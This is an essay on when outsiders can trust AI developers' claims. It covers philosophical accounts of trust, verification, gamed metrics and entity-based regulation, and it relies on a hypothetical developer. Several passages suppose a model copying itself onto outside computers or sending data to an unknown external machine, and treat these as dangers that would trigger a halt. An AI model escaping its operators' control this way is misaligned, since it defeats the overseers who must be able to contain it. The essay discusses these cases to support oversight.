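# Domain-specific and general trust in AI developers, and how either can be verified

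## What it means to trust an AI developer

The companies that build advanced AI systems know far more about them than anyone else. A customer or government that wants to know what a new system can do, how well its safeguards work, or how the company will act if something goes wrong has to rely largely on what the company says. The problem of trust in AI developers is when, and on what terms, outsiders should rely on the company's word. Some writers would limit this trust to particular tasks and to claims that outsiders can check. Others hold that trust in a developer can't sensibly be divided this way, so outsiders have to judge the company as a whole. Still others would prefer binding rules and proof, with as little need for trust as possible.

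Suppose a developer releases a new language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and software agents, and makes three statements. First, it says the model cannot guide a person without scientific training through growing a dangerous virus. Second, it says a filter in front of the model stops at least 99% of requests for help in making a chemical weapon. Third, it says it will stop development if one of its models proves able to copy itself onto outside computers and keep running there.

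The statement about the virus is a capability claim, which describes what a developer's model can or cannot do. The figure of 99 in 100 is a safeguard claim, which states how well a protective measure works. The promise to stop is a conduct claim, which describes what the company itself does or will do. These claims can fail in different ways. The capability claim may be an honest mistake if the company's testers never found the right way to ask. The safeguard claim may hold for the requests the company tried and fail for ones a determined chemist thinks up. The promise concerns a decision the company has not yet had to make, and no test of the model will show whether the company will keep it. The first two claims also contain an unstated conduct claim, that the company ran the tests it describes and would have published a result it disliked.

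### Reliance and trust

Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. Reliance is acting on the expectation that a person, a firm or a thing will perform, whatever its motives. People rely on chairs, the weather and one another's habits. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires.

Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill towards oneself. Trusting someone therefore means accepting that they could do one harm, but not expecting them to. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had counted only on his routine. In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier described the belief involved in trust as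 a belief in competence as well as goodwill.

Baier's discussion of shops comes closer to the case of a company. Customers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves may have to keep shopping there. They can rely on fear of security guards to deter the next poisoner, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him take precautions. They may also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least as long as this does not interfere with his profits. A business that buys access to the invented developer's model is in much the same position. It may count on the threat of lawsuits and lost sales to make the developer maintain the filter, and it may also believe that the developer cares whether anyone gets hurt. While both motives favor the same conduct, outsiders cannot easily tell which one the developer is acting on. The motives would conflict if the developer ever had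 to keep its promise to stop, because stopping would cost it money.

Critics argue that relying on someone's goodwill is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, several philosophers, including Onora O'Neill, object that people trust strangers without assuming they have any goodwill. A confidence trickster also relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. For a company, it is also hard to say what goodwill would consist of.

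Katherine Hawley bases trust on commitment, where Baier based it on goodwill. On Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and that she will do it. Her motive can be love, duty or fear of a penalty, and the commitment need not be explicit or welcome to her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells Hawley's example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work and lets someone else eat the leftovers. The other person relies on the leftovers but has no grounds for complaint if there are none one day. If the two had made a plan for the next day's lunch, the other person could fairly complain, because there would be something like a commitment.

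The commitment account has its own difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an implicit commitment may give little ground for predicting what anyone will do. It also reports a counterexample from Andrew Kirton, in which an enlisted sailor in the water after a shipwreck trusted his rescuers to disregard their commitment to save the officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. He felt betrayed when the rescuers kept their commitment. So people sometimes trust others to do things those others never committed to doing, or even committed to not doing. These difficulties matter little for an AI developer's published promises, which are explicit, but they matter more for what the public expects of a developer without having been promised it.

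Hawley's account fits companies' statements better than Baier's does, and it gives a workable definition of trust. To trust someone is to rely on them while taking them to have a commitment, so that failure counts as letting the truster down and not only as a malfunction. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have commitments. Karen Jones held that only things with wills can be trusted, but used "wills" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies. Hawley, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), was doubtful. She accepted that people would rather work for a trustworthy company than an untrustworthy one, but argued that the difference between being trustworthy and merely reliable does not have the same significance for organisations as for individuals. In her view, anger at a firm is often really anger at particular people in it or at the social arrangements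 around it.

Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, granted part of this objection. He allowed that the negligence behind BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico was hardly a personal slight to the people it angered, and that resentment of the kind one feels towards a person may be out of place. But he argued that an account of trust based on commitments survives the objection, because one can still ask what an organisation has committed itself to and whether it can act on that. Trusting an organisation also remains distinct from relying on it, since a corrupt politician who counts on the failings of the courts relies on them without trusting them. That seems enough to justify speaking of trust in a company, provided that the word does not imply that the company has feelings.

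Trust is an attitude toward another party, while trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and reliability that make trust in that party well placed. Either can exist without the other. A buyer may have good evidence for trusting a company that is deceiving everyone, and the public may distrust a company that is trustworthy. It is also possible to neither trust nor distrust a developer. For example, a hospital may wait for an outside test before using a new model without suspecting the developer of anything.

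*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and found that the field confuses measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. Rating scales and counts of how often people accept a system's answers record what users think and do. They do not show whether that trust is justified, and a high score may be a bad result if the system is poor.

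### Trust to do something, and trust in general

Domain-specific trust in a company means trusting it to do a stated thing within stated limits, while general trust means trusting the company as such. Philosophers call the first kind three-place trust, because it has three terms (A trusts B to do X), and the second kind two-place trust (A trusts B). In an example of three-place trust from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one may trust a neighbour to water the plants during a holiday but not to look after one's daughter. Trusting the neighbour with no particular task in mind would be two-place trust, which Hawley described as relying on someone to fulfil whatever commitments she may have. Most philosophers treat the three-place form as basic, though some dispute this.

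In domain-specific trust, the limits matter as much as the task. Baier, who preferred to speak of trusting someone *with* something one values, imagined a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. Even if she means well, she has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, because she took on more than the parents had entrusted to her. Yet trust always leaves some discretion, since the parents cannot foresee everything that might come up in an evening. Similarly, a developer whose customers trust it to block requests for chemical weapons has to decide what counts as such a request, but it would exceed that trust if it read through all its customers' files in search of suspicious chemistry.

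Someone can trust the invented developer to keep its filter at 99 in 100 without trusting it on anything else. They can consistently doubt the statement about the virus and have no opinion on whether the company would really stop. Someone who trusts the company in general expects all three statements to hold, and probably expects decent behaviour in matters the statements don't cover.

### The model, the company and whoever vouches for them

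"Trust in AI" can mean trust in a model, in the company that made it, or in the testers, auditors and regulators who vouch for either. For a model, "reliance" is the better word, because a model can malfunction but, on the usual philosophical view, has no commitments to break. Some philosophers call trust in machines a category error. A common reply is that people trust an AI system indirectly, by trusting those who built or checked it. This may well describe what users do, but it leaves open what it means to trust each of those parties.

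*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a user's trust in an AI assistant from their trust in its developer. The paper was written at Google, itself an AI developer, and makes a philosophical argument without experiments. It defines an assistant as a system that plans and carries out tasks for a user, such as organising a party and paying for the venue. For both the assistant and the developer, it separates trust in competence, the ability to do what the user expects, from trust in alignment, a fit with the user's values and interests.

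On this account, a user's trust in an assistant is well directed if the assistant can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with the user. The developer therefore needs the competence to build a capable assistant, and the competence, motives and commitments to build an aligned one. Good intentions are not enough, since a medical assistant trained on posts from a forum where laypeople discuss their illnesses may give persuasive but unsafe advice without the developer intending it. A travel assistant designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for preferential treatment, by contrast, does what its developer intended, but the user has misjudged the developer's motives.

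A developer needs both skill and the right motive to build a competent and aligned assistant, so proof that an assistant was competent and aligned would show that its developer had both on that occasion. It would not show that the developer would give up a profitable project next year, unless we also assume that people who are careful in the one respect are careful in the other. Nor does a developer's general trustworthiness prove that its assistant is competent and aligned. If the invented developer has kept every promise it ever made, we have more reason to believe that its report on the virus tests is honest, but the model may still be able to do things that the developer failed to find.

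When an outside laboratory confirms the capability claim, the same two questions apply to the laboratory: whether it was competent to run the test, and whether its interests lie with the public or with the company that may be paying it. Its reputation supports the claim about the virus only to the extent that it tested for that and saw enough of the model to judge. A certificate for the filter is not evidence that the developer will keep its promise to stop. Manzini and colleagues wanted evidence from three sources: the design of the assistant, the developer's internal practices, and third parties such as auditors and regulators. They argued that design alone is not enough because developers cannot foresee every use, and that commercial aims put pressure on internal practices. They also acknowledged that "the developer" is often a simplification, since one company may build a model and another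 may turn it into a product.

### Verification, assurance and opacity

Bennett described three ways to find out whether a local factory is polluting the water. One can take the company's word, study the evidence it submitted to the regulator, or test the waste water oneself. An outsider has the same three options for the claim about the virus, and can read the developer's announcement, go through its test results, or test the model independently.

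Verification means gathering evidence that lets someone other than the claimant tell whether a claim is true. The claim must be precise enough that it could turn out false, a requirement Manzini and colleagues adopted from earlier work on AI development by Miles Brundage and others. For example, "at least 99 of every 100 requests" is precise enough, unlike "our filters are robust." In the review by Mehrotra and colleagues, 34 of the 43 papers gave no explicit method of verification or of validation, which is the same kind of check under the conditions of real use. Of the nine that did, five used surveys, which are better at measuring what people think of a system than what it does.

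Assurance is how much justified confidence a body of evidence gives in a claim. The developer's unsupported statement about its filter gives some assurance. Its full test records usually give more, and an independent repetition of the tests usually gives more still.

How much assurance anyone can get about a model depends partly on how opaque it is. Large language models are opaque in the sense that people cannot currently explain or predict their outputs by inspecting their workings. Developers and outsiders alike learn what such a model does mainly by trying it, and some behaviour stays hidden until someone tries an unusual input or trains the model further. Manzini and colleagues concluded that documents about such a system can signal trustworthiness but cannot fully prove it, and that some need for trust always remains. Opacity affects the claim about the virus most directly, because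 it is a claim that the model cannot do something, and a tester who fails to get the model to do it may only have asked in the wrong way. The promise to stop is uncertain for a different reason, which is that a complete understanding of the model would show whether it can copy itself but not what the company's directors would do if they learned that it can.

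## The case for trusting developers task by task

Most people already divide their trust by task, and the case for treating AI developers the same way starts there. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC radio lectures, O'Neill (2002) said she might trust a schoolteacher to teach her child arithmetic but not citizenship, her GP with a sore throat but not a heart attack, and her bank with her current account but not her life savings. Pollsters who ask whether people trust teachers or banks make them average these judgements, which hides the distinctions people use when they decide whom to rely on. Asking whether AI companies can be trusted hides the same kind of distinctions.

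### Placing trust well

O'Neill argued in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture from March 2009, during the financial crisis, that trust is valuable to those who give it only if they place it well. One of her examples was the supposedly canny professionals who gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She wanted people to trust only the trustworthy, not simply to trust more, and for that they need evidence. The University of Cambridge's *O'Neill 1*, an account of her influence on public life, quotes her as saying that people need some sense of others' "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters." In the audit lecture, she added motivation to the list.

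The argument for scoping depends on the words "in the relevant matters". O'Neill distinguished attitudes, which people hold towards whole classes such as bankers or journalists, from judgements, which they make about particular cases. People can hold an attitude despite any amount of contrary evidence, but a judgement that ignores the evidence is a bad one. She thought people usually need to know whether to believe a particular claim or rely on a particular commitment, and seldom need to know how trustworthy an institution is overall. After a road accident, for instance, they may have to judge whether one driver's account of the damage is true and whether the other will keep a promise to pay for it.

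She also argued that examples of someone acting well or badly could not, even in principle, demonstrate that the person is trustworthy or untrustworthy in general. This is a strong point against newspapers that condemn a profession over one scandal. But it is weaker than it looks, because a single episode may still be evidence of misconduct elsewhere, even if it doesn't prove it.

O'Neill thought that judging a claim requires considering who makes it. In her view, people who fall for pyramid schemes have clearly inadequate evidence about the sellers. Her sensible computer buyer, who knows little about computers, looks at the brand name and guarantee as well as the specification. So on her account the question should be narrow, but some of the evidence will be about the company making the claim.

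Messinger (2023) made the same point in *Trust is a two-argument function*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum. She wanted people to talk more about trusting someone in a given domain, or on a given measure, and less about trusting them in general. She wrote that organisations, like people, have strengths and weaknesses, and that being specific guards against halo and horn effects, in which one good or bad quality colours the view of everything else. Her "two arguments" are the party and the domain. Philosophers also count the truster, so they would call this three-place trust, not two-place trust. The post offers no evidence, but the risk it identifies matters with companies. For example, a developer with an excellent filter against dangerous requests may get credit it has not earned for its promises about the future.

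### Jones on competence and Hardin on interest

Karen Jones argued in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* that trustworthiness itself, and not only the evidence for it, is specific to a domain. She defined basic trustworthiness as a relation between two parties within a domain. B is trustworthy with respect to A in that domain if B is competent there and would treat the fact that A is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. Something more urgent can override that reason, but not easily. On this definition nobody can be trustworthy in every domain, because trustworthiness requires competence and human beings have a "patchwork of competences".

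Under this definition, a party is trustworthy to particular people as well as on particular subjects. A developer might take great care to do what its business customers count on it for, but little care over what it owes people who have never dealt with it and would suffer if someone released a virus. Different people may also count on the same party for incompatible things. Jones's example is a spy who has infiltrated a genocidal enemy and can be trustworthy to a liberation army only by betraying that enemy. Similarly, a developer's investors may count on it to keep building when the public counts on it to stop. If so, we can't say whether the company is trustworthy without specifying to whom and for what.

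Jones's support for limiting trust to particular domains does not extend to honesty. She pointed out that people who lack the competence to be trustworthy in many domains are not ethically at fault, since nobody can do everything, but that people who lack the skills honesty requires are, because those skills are part of the virtue. She also thought people want more than basic trustworthiness from those they depend on. What she called rich trustworthiness includes knowing the limits of one's competence and signalling them accurately. For a developer, this would mean saying plainly which dangers it has not tested for. Such candour is not specific to one domain, so a company that hides the gaps in its biology tests gives outsiders a reason to wonder about its chemistry tests too.

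The political theorist Russell Hardin also concluded that trust is limited to particular matters, but for a different reason. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argued that people trust someone on a matter when they think he has his own reasons to look after their interests in it. The trusted person wants the relationship to continue, so their interests become part of his own, which Hardin called encapsulated interest. The relationship sets the limits of this trust. A supplier who wants next year's order has a reason to deliver this year's goods on time, but the order gives him no reason to look after the buyer's health.

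This describes the position of a large customer quite well. A bank that pays the invented developer for access every month, and could move to a competitor, has reason to expect the developer to maintain the service. But Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, noted that nobody can have vast numbers of such relationships, and that even existing ones do not support very large stakes. He asked readers to whom they would sell a house on a legally unenforceable promise of monthly payments for 20 years. Trusting a developer to halt its main business if a model becomes dangerous is more like selling that house than like buying a month of access. For people without such a relationship, Hardin pointed to certification by third parties, such as a professional body that tests competence.

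Hardin's theory doesn't always divide trust by subject. If a company would lose its reputation and all its customers over any one failure, it has an interest in everything those customers care about, and they have grounds to trust it on all of that. But if the interest disappears, narrowing the task won't restore it. Jones argued this second point with an example Hardin had taken from *The Brothers Karamazov*. The merchant Trifonov and an army officer make money together by using army funds. When the officer's posting ends, dealing with him is no longer profitable, so Trifonov keeps the last loan and denies that there was ever an arrangement. Jones concluded that Trifonov had never responded to the officer's dependence on him, only to his own advantage, which for a while required the same behaviour.

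Her objection is weaker where the developer's interest is likely to last. The bank can plan around the developer's wish to keep selling to it, whether or not the bank calls this trust. The objection is stronger against the promise to stop, because that promise matters only when the developer would gain by breaking it.

### Four premises and three claims

O'Neill, Hardin and Jones made arguments that were not about AI companies but can be combined into a case for deciding task by task whether to trust a developer. The case has four premises. A developer is more competent at some tasks than others. Evidence about a developer bears on particular matters. A narrow claim can be proved false in a way that a broad one can't. And when a narrow claim fails, outsiders can respond without condemning everything else the company does. If all four hold, outsiders who decide task by task should make fewer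 mistakes than those who trust a developer with everything or nothing.

The premises do not apply equally well to both the hypothetical developer's claims about the virus and the filter and its promise to stop if a model can copy itself.

Uneven competence is most plausible for the virus claim and the filter. To test the virus claim, a company needs biologists who know where beginners go wrong and testers who are good at drawing hidden abilities out of a model. To build the filter, it needs chemists and engineers who can keep it working while millions of people use it. A company could easily be strong in one and weak in the other. Unlike a person, it can hire for skills it lacks, but only if it notices the lack. Still, one overworked safety team might run both projects, and then a weakness in one would be evidence about the other. Keeping the promise takes enough skill to detect self-copying,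 but beyond that it depends on whether the directors will accept what the company would lose by stopping, which has little to do with uneven skill.

The premise about evidence also works well for the filter. Testing the filter with requests about nerve agents shows how it handles such requests, but not whether the model could help someone with a virus. Nor do results on the virus show how well the filter works. But both claims also depend on the developer having reported its tests honestly, and evidence for that comes from how the company behaves generally. Almost all the available evidence about the promise also concerns the company as a whole, such as whether it has ever given up revenue for the sake of safety, who has the authority to order a halt, and what those people stand to lose.

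A precisely worded claim is easier to refute. Suppose an outside laboratory sends the filter 1,000 requests of the kind the developer had in mind. If the filter stops 99% of them, about 10 should get through. Chance might raise that to 15, but 50 would be practically impossible, so if 50 got through, the laboratory could say that the claim was false. It could not test a vague assurance this way. The virus claim is also precise enough for everyone to know that one good demonstration would refute it, although 100 failed attempts would not prove it.

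The promise to stop is different, because nobody can catch the company breaking it until a model can copy itself, and by then the danger has arrived. Scoping can still help by breaking the promise into smaller claims about conduct that outsiders could refute today. The developer might say that it tests every new model for self-copying before release, that a named committee can order a halt without the chief executive's consent, and that it will publish the committee's decisions. But however the promise is worded, no laboratory test can show whether the committee would order a halt when doing so would lose a great deal of money.

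Perhaps the most attractive premise is that failures can be contained. If the laboratory finds that the filter stops only 95% of requests, a customer can demand a repair, add its own filter or switch off the model for chemistry, while still using it to translate letters. The developer knows exactly what to fix. Under general trust, the same customer would have to either overlook the failure or drop the company, and a developer that expected to lose everything over one bad result would have a strong motive to hide it. Likewise, a filter that does stop 99% of requests earns the company trust only in that filter.

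All this assumes an honest mistake. O'Neill distinguished error from deception with the example of a passer-by who gives a stranger wrong directions in good faith. The mistake is annoying, but a deliberate lie would be a betrayal. If the developer believed its figure of 99%, the failure is evidence about its chemistry and engineering. If it knew the true figure was 95% and published 99% anyway, the company's results on the virus also lose much of their value. The premise therefore applies to failures of competence but not to dishonesty. The premise also gives little reassurance about the promise to stop, because if the company broke that promise, outsiders might have no way to contain the consequences.

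### When the measure replaces the work

The best-known objection to trusting by checkable claims comes from O'Neill herself. Much of her 2002 argument attacked the targets and rankings that British governments had imposed on schools, hospitals, universities and the police. She said that officials chose indicators because they were easy to measure and control, and that even the people who devised them knew they were at best substitutes for the real objectives. People then worked to meet the indicators. If one examination board set easier papers, schools had a reason to choose it even where the syllabus was worse. Hospitals had a reason to concentrate on whichever procedures shortened their waiting lists fastest, whatever the medical priorities. The public then blamed teachers and doctors for responding to these incentives, as the government had required them to do.

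The developer's filter can be gamed in the same way. Once customers and officials judge it by the share of dangerous requests it stops, the company can raise that share by tuning the filter to requests that testers are known to use, or by blocking everything that mentions a toxic chemical, including a farmer's question about pesticide. Neither would make a chemical attack less likely. In her lecture on audit, O'Neill complained that school league tables count passes in all subjects as though they were equivalent. Reporting that a filter stops 99 in 100 dangerous requests similarly treats all requests as equivalent. A filter could achieve that rate by stopping 99 clumsy questions from curious teenagers, yet let through the one from a trained chemist, which it most needed to stop.

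A developer that has promised to stop if a model "proves able" to copy itself can also avoid stopping by setting the standard of proof so high that no model meets it, or by declining to run the test.

O'Neill's other complaint was that the public may be unable to use the evidence. In the audit lecture she said that a system of accountability should give institutions a reason to perform well and help the public decide whether to trust them. A system may do the first and fail at the second. Her example was the consent form. Patients sign long documents they can't understand, and the signature protects the doctor from liability. The doctor may well be trustworthy, but the patient can't tell from the form, and a shorter, honest explanation might have earned more trust. Similarly, experts may learn a great deal from 200 pages of a developer's test results, but most readers can't use them to decide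 whether to trust the developer.

The evidence that measured accountability has damaged trust is weaker than the argument about incentives. O'Neill observed that reported trust had fallen over the same decades in which accountability grew, and was astonished that so few people had studied why. But the two trends may have separate causes, and she had argued in 2002 that polls are a poor guide to whom people actually trust, though her account of incentives doesn't depend on them.

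Her criticism limits the case for scoping because it shows that a claim can be specific, checkable and true, and still be a poor reason to rely on anyone. It doesn't defeat the case, because judging developers as a whole has the same problem. A company can also cultivate a general reputation for safety for its own sake, and a single overall rating would throw away even more information than a league table. Her examples show that someone has to judge whether a claim matters before asking whether it is true, and that they can't make that judgment from any figure.

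O'Neill's own remedy keeps the judgements specific. In 2002 she called for "intelligent accountability", in which institutions keep some room to govern themselves and give an account of their successes and failures to independent people with the time and experience to assess it. For the filter, chemists would check which requests got through as well as how many, and could change the requests between trials. Customers who cannot follow the chemistry would have to trust the chemists, but only with this one task, and they could ask questions about it that need no expertise. According to the University of Cambridge, the Leveson Inquiry into the British press endorsed principles in which O'Neill asked journalists to be open about who pays them, what interests they have and what errors they have made. A hospital manager who knows no chemistry can likewise find out whether the developer paid for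 the test, whether it could have stopped the chemists from publishing a bad result, and whether the chemists have ever corrected a mistake.

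## The case for judging the developer as a whole

When the hospital manager asks who paid for the chemists' test of the filter and whether the developer could have suppressed the results, she is asking how the company treats bad news. The answer matters just as much for the virus claim and the promise to stop. People who favor judging a developer as a whole think outsiders can't avoid this kind of question, however narrow the claims they rely on.

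### What the claims leave out

The hypothetical developer has made claims about a virus, a chemical weapons filter and self-copying, but not about whether the model can break into computer networks. Somebody at the company decided which dangers to test for, how long to spend on each, and which results to publish.

A developer's staff will have to act in situations that nobody planned for. Suppose an engineer notices that the model has been sending data to a computer outside the company, and she can't tell why. Shutting down the service would cut off hospitals that use it, but leaving it on might make things worse. No published claim covers the case. Like parents who leave a babysitter some discretion, outsiders depend on her judgement, and also on whether her managers will back her and whether the company will tell anyone afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the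 economist Partha Dasgupta, notes that trust matters before we can monitor what others do.

More claims would leave fewer gaps, but no list will cover everything a general-purpose model can do. The company also usually chooses which claims to offer. Suppose it ran 20 tests, liked 17 of the results, and published claims about only those 17. An outside laboratory could repeat the 17 tests and confirm every claim, and people reading the laboratory's report would never learn of the other three. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the tests itself. But the company's staff would still know better where the model was likely to fail, and the regulator would depend on them to say so.

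This argument shows that outsiders need some view of how the company behaves when no claim applies, but not that the view should be favourable. A business that can't form a favourable one may buy elsewhere, or use the model only where a surprise would do little damage. People who never chose to deal with the developer don't have those options, because a released virus would reach them anyway. Their governments have to decide whether to let the company continue operating.

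### Trusting someone without a task in mind

Faulkner (2015) argued in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic* that people trust someone to do things because they trust that person, rejecting the usual view that general trust is built up from trust in particular matters. "X trusts Y" can't mean that X trusts Y to do everything, since nobody trusts anyone that far. He argued that it can't mean trusting Y to do a shorter list of things either, because there is no particular thing for which X must rely on Y. Trusting a friend implies trusting her to do something or other, but trusting a mechanic with a repair doesn't imply trusting him more generally.

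Faulkner also considered what happens when trust is lost. A customer who doesn't rely on her mechanic to deliver her mail doesn't distrust him as a postman. But Faulkner thought she does distrust him if she has always accepted his quotes without seeking a second one and then stops presuming they are honest. That conclusion seems hasty, because she might learn that he had been honest only because his boss checked every bill, and not know what to think of him.

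Faulkner's last argument starts from Baier's claim that any account of trust should allow for an infant's trust in its parents. An infant can't think about what its mother has committed herself to, or imagine how its dependence looks to her. It just has confidence in her. Faulkner concluded that if this is trust, then trusting a person is more basic than trusting a person to do something.

Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton reached a similar view in 2017 by comparing trust with love and friendship. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they pointed out that hardly anyone would say Antony loved Cleopatra for some particular thing, and suggested that trust may be the same. One can reply that trust is unlike love in this respect. But Hawley defines general trust as relying on someone to fulfil whatever commitments she may have, which doesn't make it a separate attitude. If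 that definition works, the case for general trust hardly depends on the comparison with love.

Faulkner thought it did not work, partly because the trustworthy thing to do may differ from what one was trusted to do. In his example, someone set on a plan that will end badly asks to borrow a friend's car. The friend judges the consequences fairly and refuses. The person who asked feels let down, but the friend has done what a trustworthy person should.

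This example is a stronger argument against judging a developer by its list of claims than the infant or Antony. A bank that pays for access trusts the developer to keep the model running. If the developer switches it off for a day because of the unexplained data transfers, it fails to do the one thing the bank trusted it to do, but it may still have acted as a trustworthy company should. Hawley could fairly answer that the developer also had a commitment to avoid serious harm and kept the more important one, but then "whatever commitments she may have" includes commitments nobody wrote down. The bank can't learn from the developer's published claims whether it accepts those commitments.

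Infants are a poor model for customers and regulators because an infant can't choose whom to trust or check whether that person is trustworthy. Even if trust begins this way, a regulator has no reason to trust a company like that.

### Trust when circumstances change

Someone who trusts the developer only with its filter must still assume something about the company that testing the filter can't show. D'Cruz (2015), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Moral Consequence of Consistency*, made a general version of this argument against the situationists, philosophers who think that circumstances explain conduct far better than character does. They cite experiments in which trivial changes had large effects. In one, finding a dime made people 22 times more likely to help a stranger pick up dropped papers. In another, passers-by in a hurry were six times less likely to help someone in distress.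 Situationists conclude that people have at most "local" traits, which hold only in a narrow range of conditions. D'Cruz thought this conclusion went well beyond the evidence, but he accepted it for the sake of argument to see what it would imply for trust.

He concluded that trust would not survive. Parents who think their babysitter would neglect the child if her friends came round don't really trust her, even if her friends live far away and are very unlikely to visit. The parents are only predicting that circumstances will stay the same. To trust her, they must expect her to look after the child even if circumstances change, unless something happens that would excuse her, such as an aneurysm.

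A developer's filter may stop 99 in 100 dangerous requests today, when the company is under no particular pressure. A customer who trusts the developer to maintain that rate expects it to hold even when the company's largest client complains about blocked chemistry questions, a competitor is about to launch a better model, or the engineer who built the filter leaves. A test run today is weak evidence that it will. Even very narrow trust therefore depends on a judgement about the company.

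But that judgement need not cover everything the company does. D'Cruz allowed that people often trust someone in one sphere and not in another. In a later paper, *Trust within Limits* (2018), he argued against Faulkner, and against Domenicucci and Holton, that the basic notion of trust is trusting someone in a particular domain. If he is right, the filter's users must judge how the company looks after its safeguards under pressure but can ignore how it treats its shareholders. His philosophical argument doesn't establish whether good conduct in one domain predicts good conduct in another, which is an empirical question.

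D'Cruz also thought that elaborate back-up plans were incompatible with trust. If Ingrid makes Seth promise to leave the macaroons for her dinner guests, then buys ice cream in case he eats them, she doesn't trust him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, suggests that a parent who buys extra insurance before lending a teenager the car can still trust the teenager. Governments should plan for a developer's failure whichever view is right, because the harm could be serious.

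### Whether a company has a character to judge

A person's character may be less stable than people think, and a company's seems even less stable, because its staff leave, its directors change, and its owners can sell it.

In *Trustworthy groups and organisations*, Hawley compared an organisation's public statements to readings from a complex machine. The people who designed, operated or maintained the machine may be to blame for a false reading even if none of them vouched for it, and outsiders can resent them without knowing who they are. But Hawley also described how organisations shape their members. Sanctions, rewards and entry requirements can make members more trustworthy, and culture can influence whether they put defending the company, championing the client or blowing the whistle first. So even a sceptic about trusting companies has reason to ask what kind of conduct a developer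 encourages in its staff.

Clark (2024), in *The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, argued that organisations can themselves be trustworthy. On his account, people form an organisation when they each offer to follow a shared decision-making structure with set roles and procedures. Such an organisation can act for reasons of its own, so it can recognise that it has invited others to rely on it and give the resulting obligation proper weight in its decisions.

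If Clark is right, a company's dispositions can survive staff turnover. For example, a rule that two named officers must approve every virus test before a release can outlast the people in those jobs, and it can stop a hurried employee from skipping a step. In this respect a company may be steadier than a person. But new officers may sign without understanding what the tests are for. Anyone who thought well of the company because of the people running its tests should reconsider if most of them leave.

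A change of control is more serious, because new owners can replace the directors and rewrite the procedures. The company that promised to stop would still exist legally, but the people who intended to keep that promise might have no say in its decisions.

Clark worried that because a business needs a surplus to survive, it will often put economic reasons ahead of its obligations to those who rely on it. He thought a business could overcome this, but only if it gave those obligations much more weight, made that attitude difficult to change, and had investors who accepted it and used their influence to support it. He thought the large, powerful businesses whose trustworthiness matters most were unlikely to be trustworthy at present.

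His conditions suggest that outsiders should ask who can dismiss the committee that would order a halt, whether investors have agreed to bear the loss, and how many people would have to consent before the company could withdraw its promise.

AI developers may not meet these conditions. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that within two years all three leading developers retreated from their own safety commitments or found ways around them, and that no external standard prevented this. The group is arguing for enforceable federal rules, and a company may have good reasons to revise a commitment. Still, a developer that can rewrite its commitments whenever it likes has not made its good intentions hard to change.

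### Regulating companies instead of models

The law can regulate a company as a whole without requiring anyone to trust it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed this for "frontier" developers, the companies that build the most powerful systems. They counted five to ten such developers in the United States. Under entity-based regulation, a company's characteristics determine whether the rules apply to it, and the rules cover its activities as well as its models.

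Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They offered this only as an illustration. Lawmakers could choose another sum, count only spending on computing power, or cover every company that has trained at least one very large model.

They preferred a trigger of this kind because rules based on the properties of models go out of date quickly. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, which performed better when it had more time to work on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. It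 is also hard for regulators to decide what counts as training, for example whether to include computing power spent on failed runs.

A law could instead apply to any model that shows dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, at a time when the public depends on developers to find them.

They also argued that some dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than from a model. A developer might guard a technical secret so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish an internal body meant to prevent such failures. Two models may also be dangerous only in combination. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable model with no dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has some. An outsider who tested each model separately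 could pass both and miss the danger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI developers with banks rather than drug makers. A medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. They thought a widely used AI system was more like the financial product because its safety depends on continuous monitoring. This is a reason one might regulate the company, but it doesn't show whether bank regulation has worked well.

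They took no position on how strict the rules should be. At a minimum, developers might have to disclose how they train and test their systems, how they watch for insider threats, and whether dangerous abilities have appeared. If developers reported at regular intervals, nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one. Stricter rules might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest rules would resemble those for nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspections.

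The paper considers two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. The paper notes that courts and regulators already have ways of dealing with this, and suggests that such tricks would be obvious among so few firms. It treats the second objection, that dangerous abilities will spread to smaller developers whom the rules don't cover, as harder to answer. It concedes that it has no very good solution, but argues that the leading firms would still need rules of their own.

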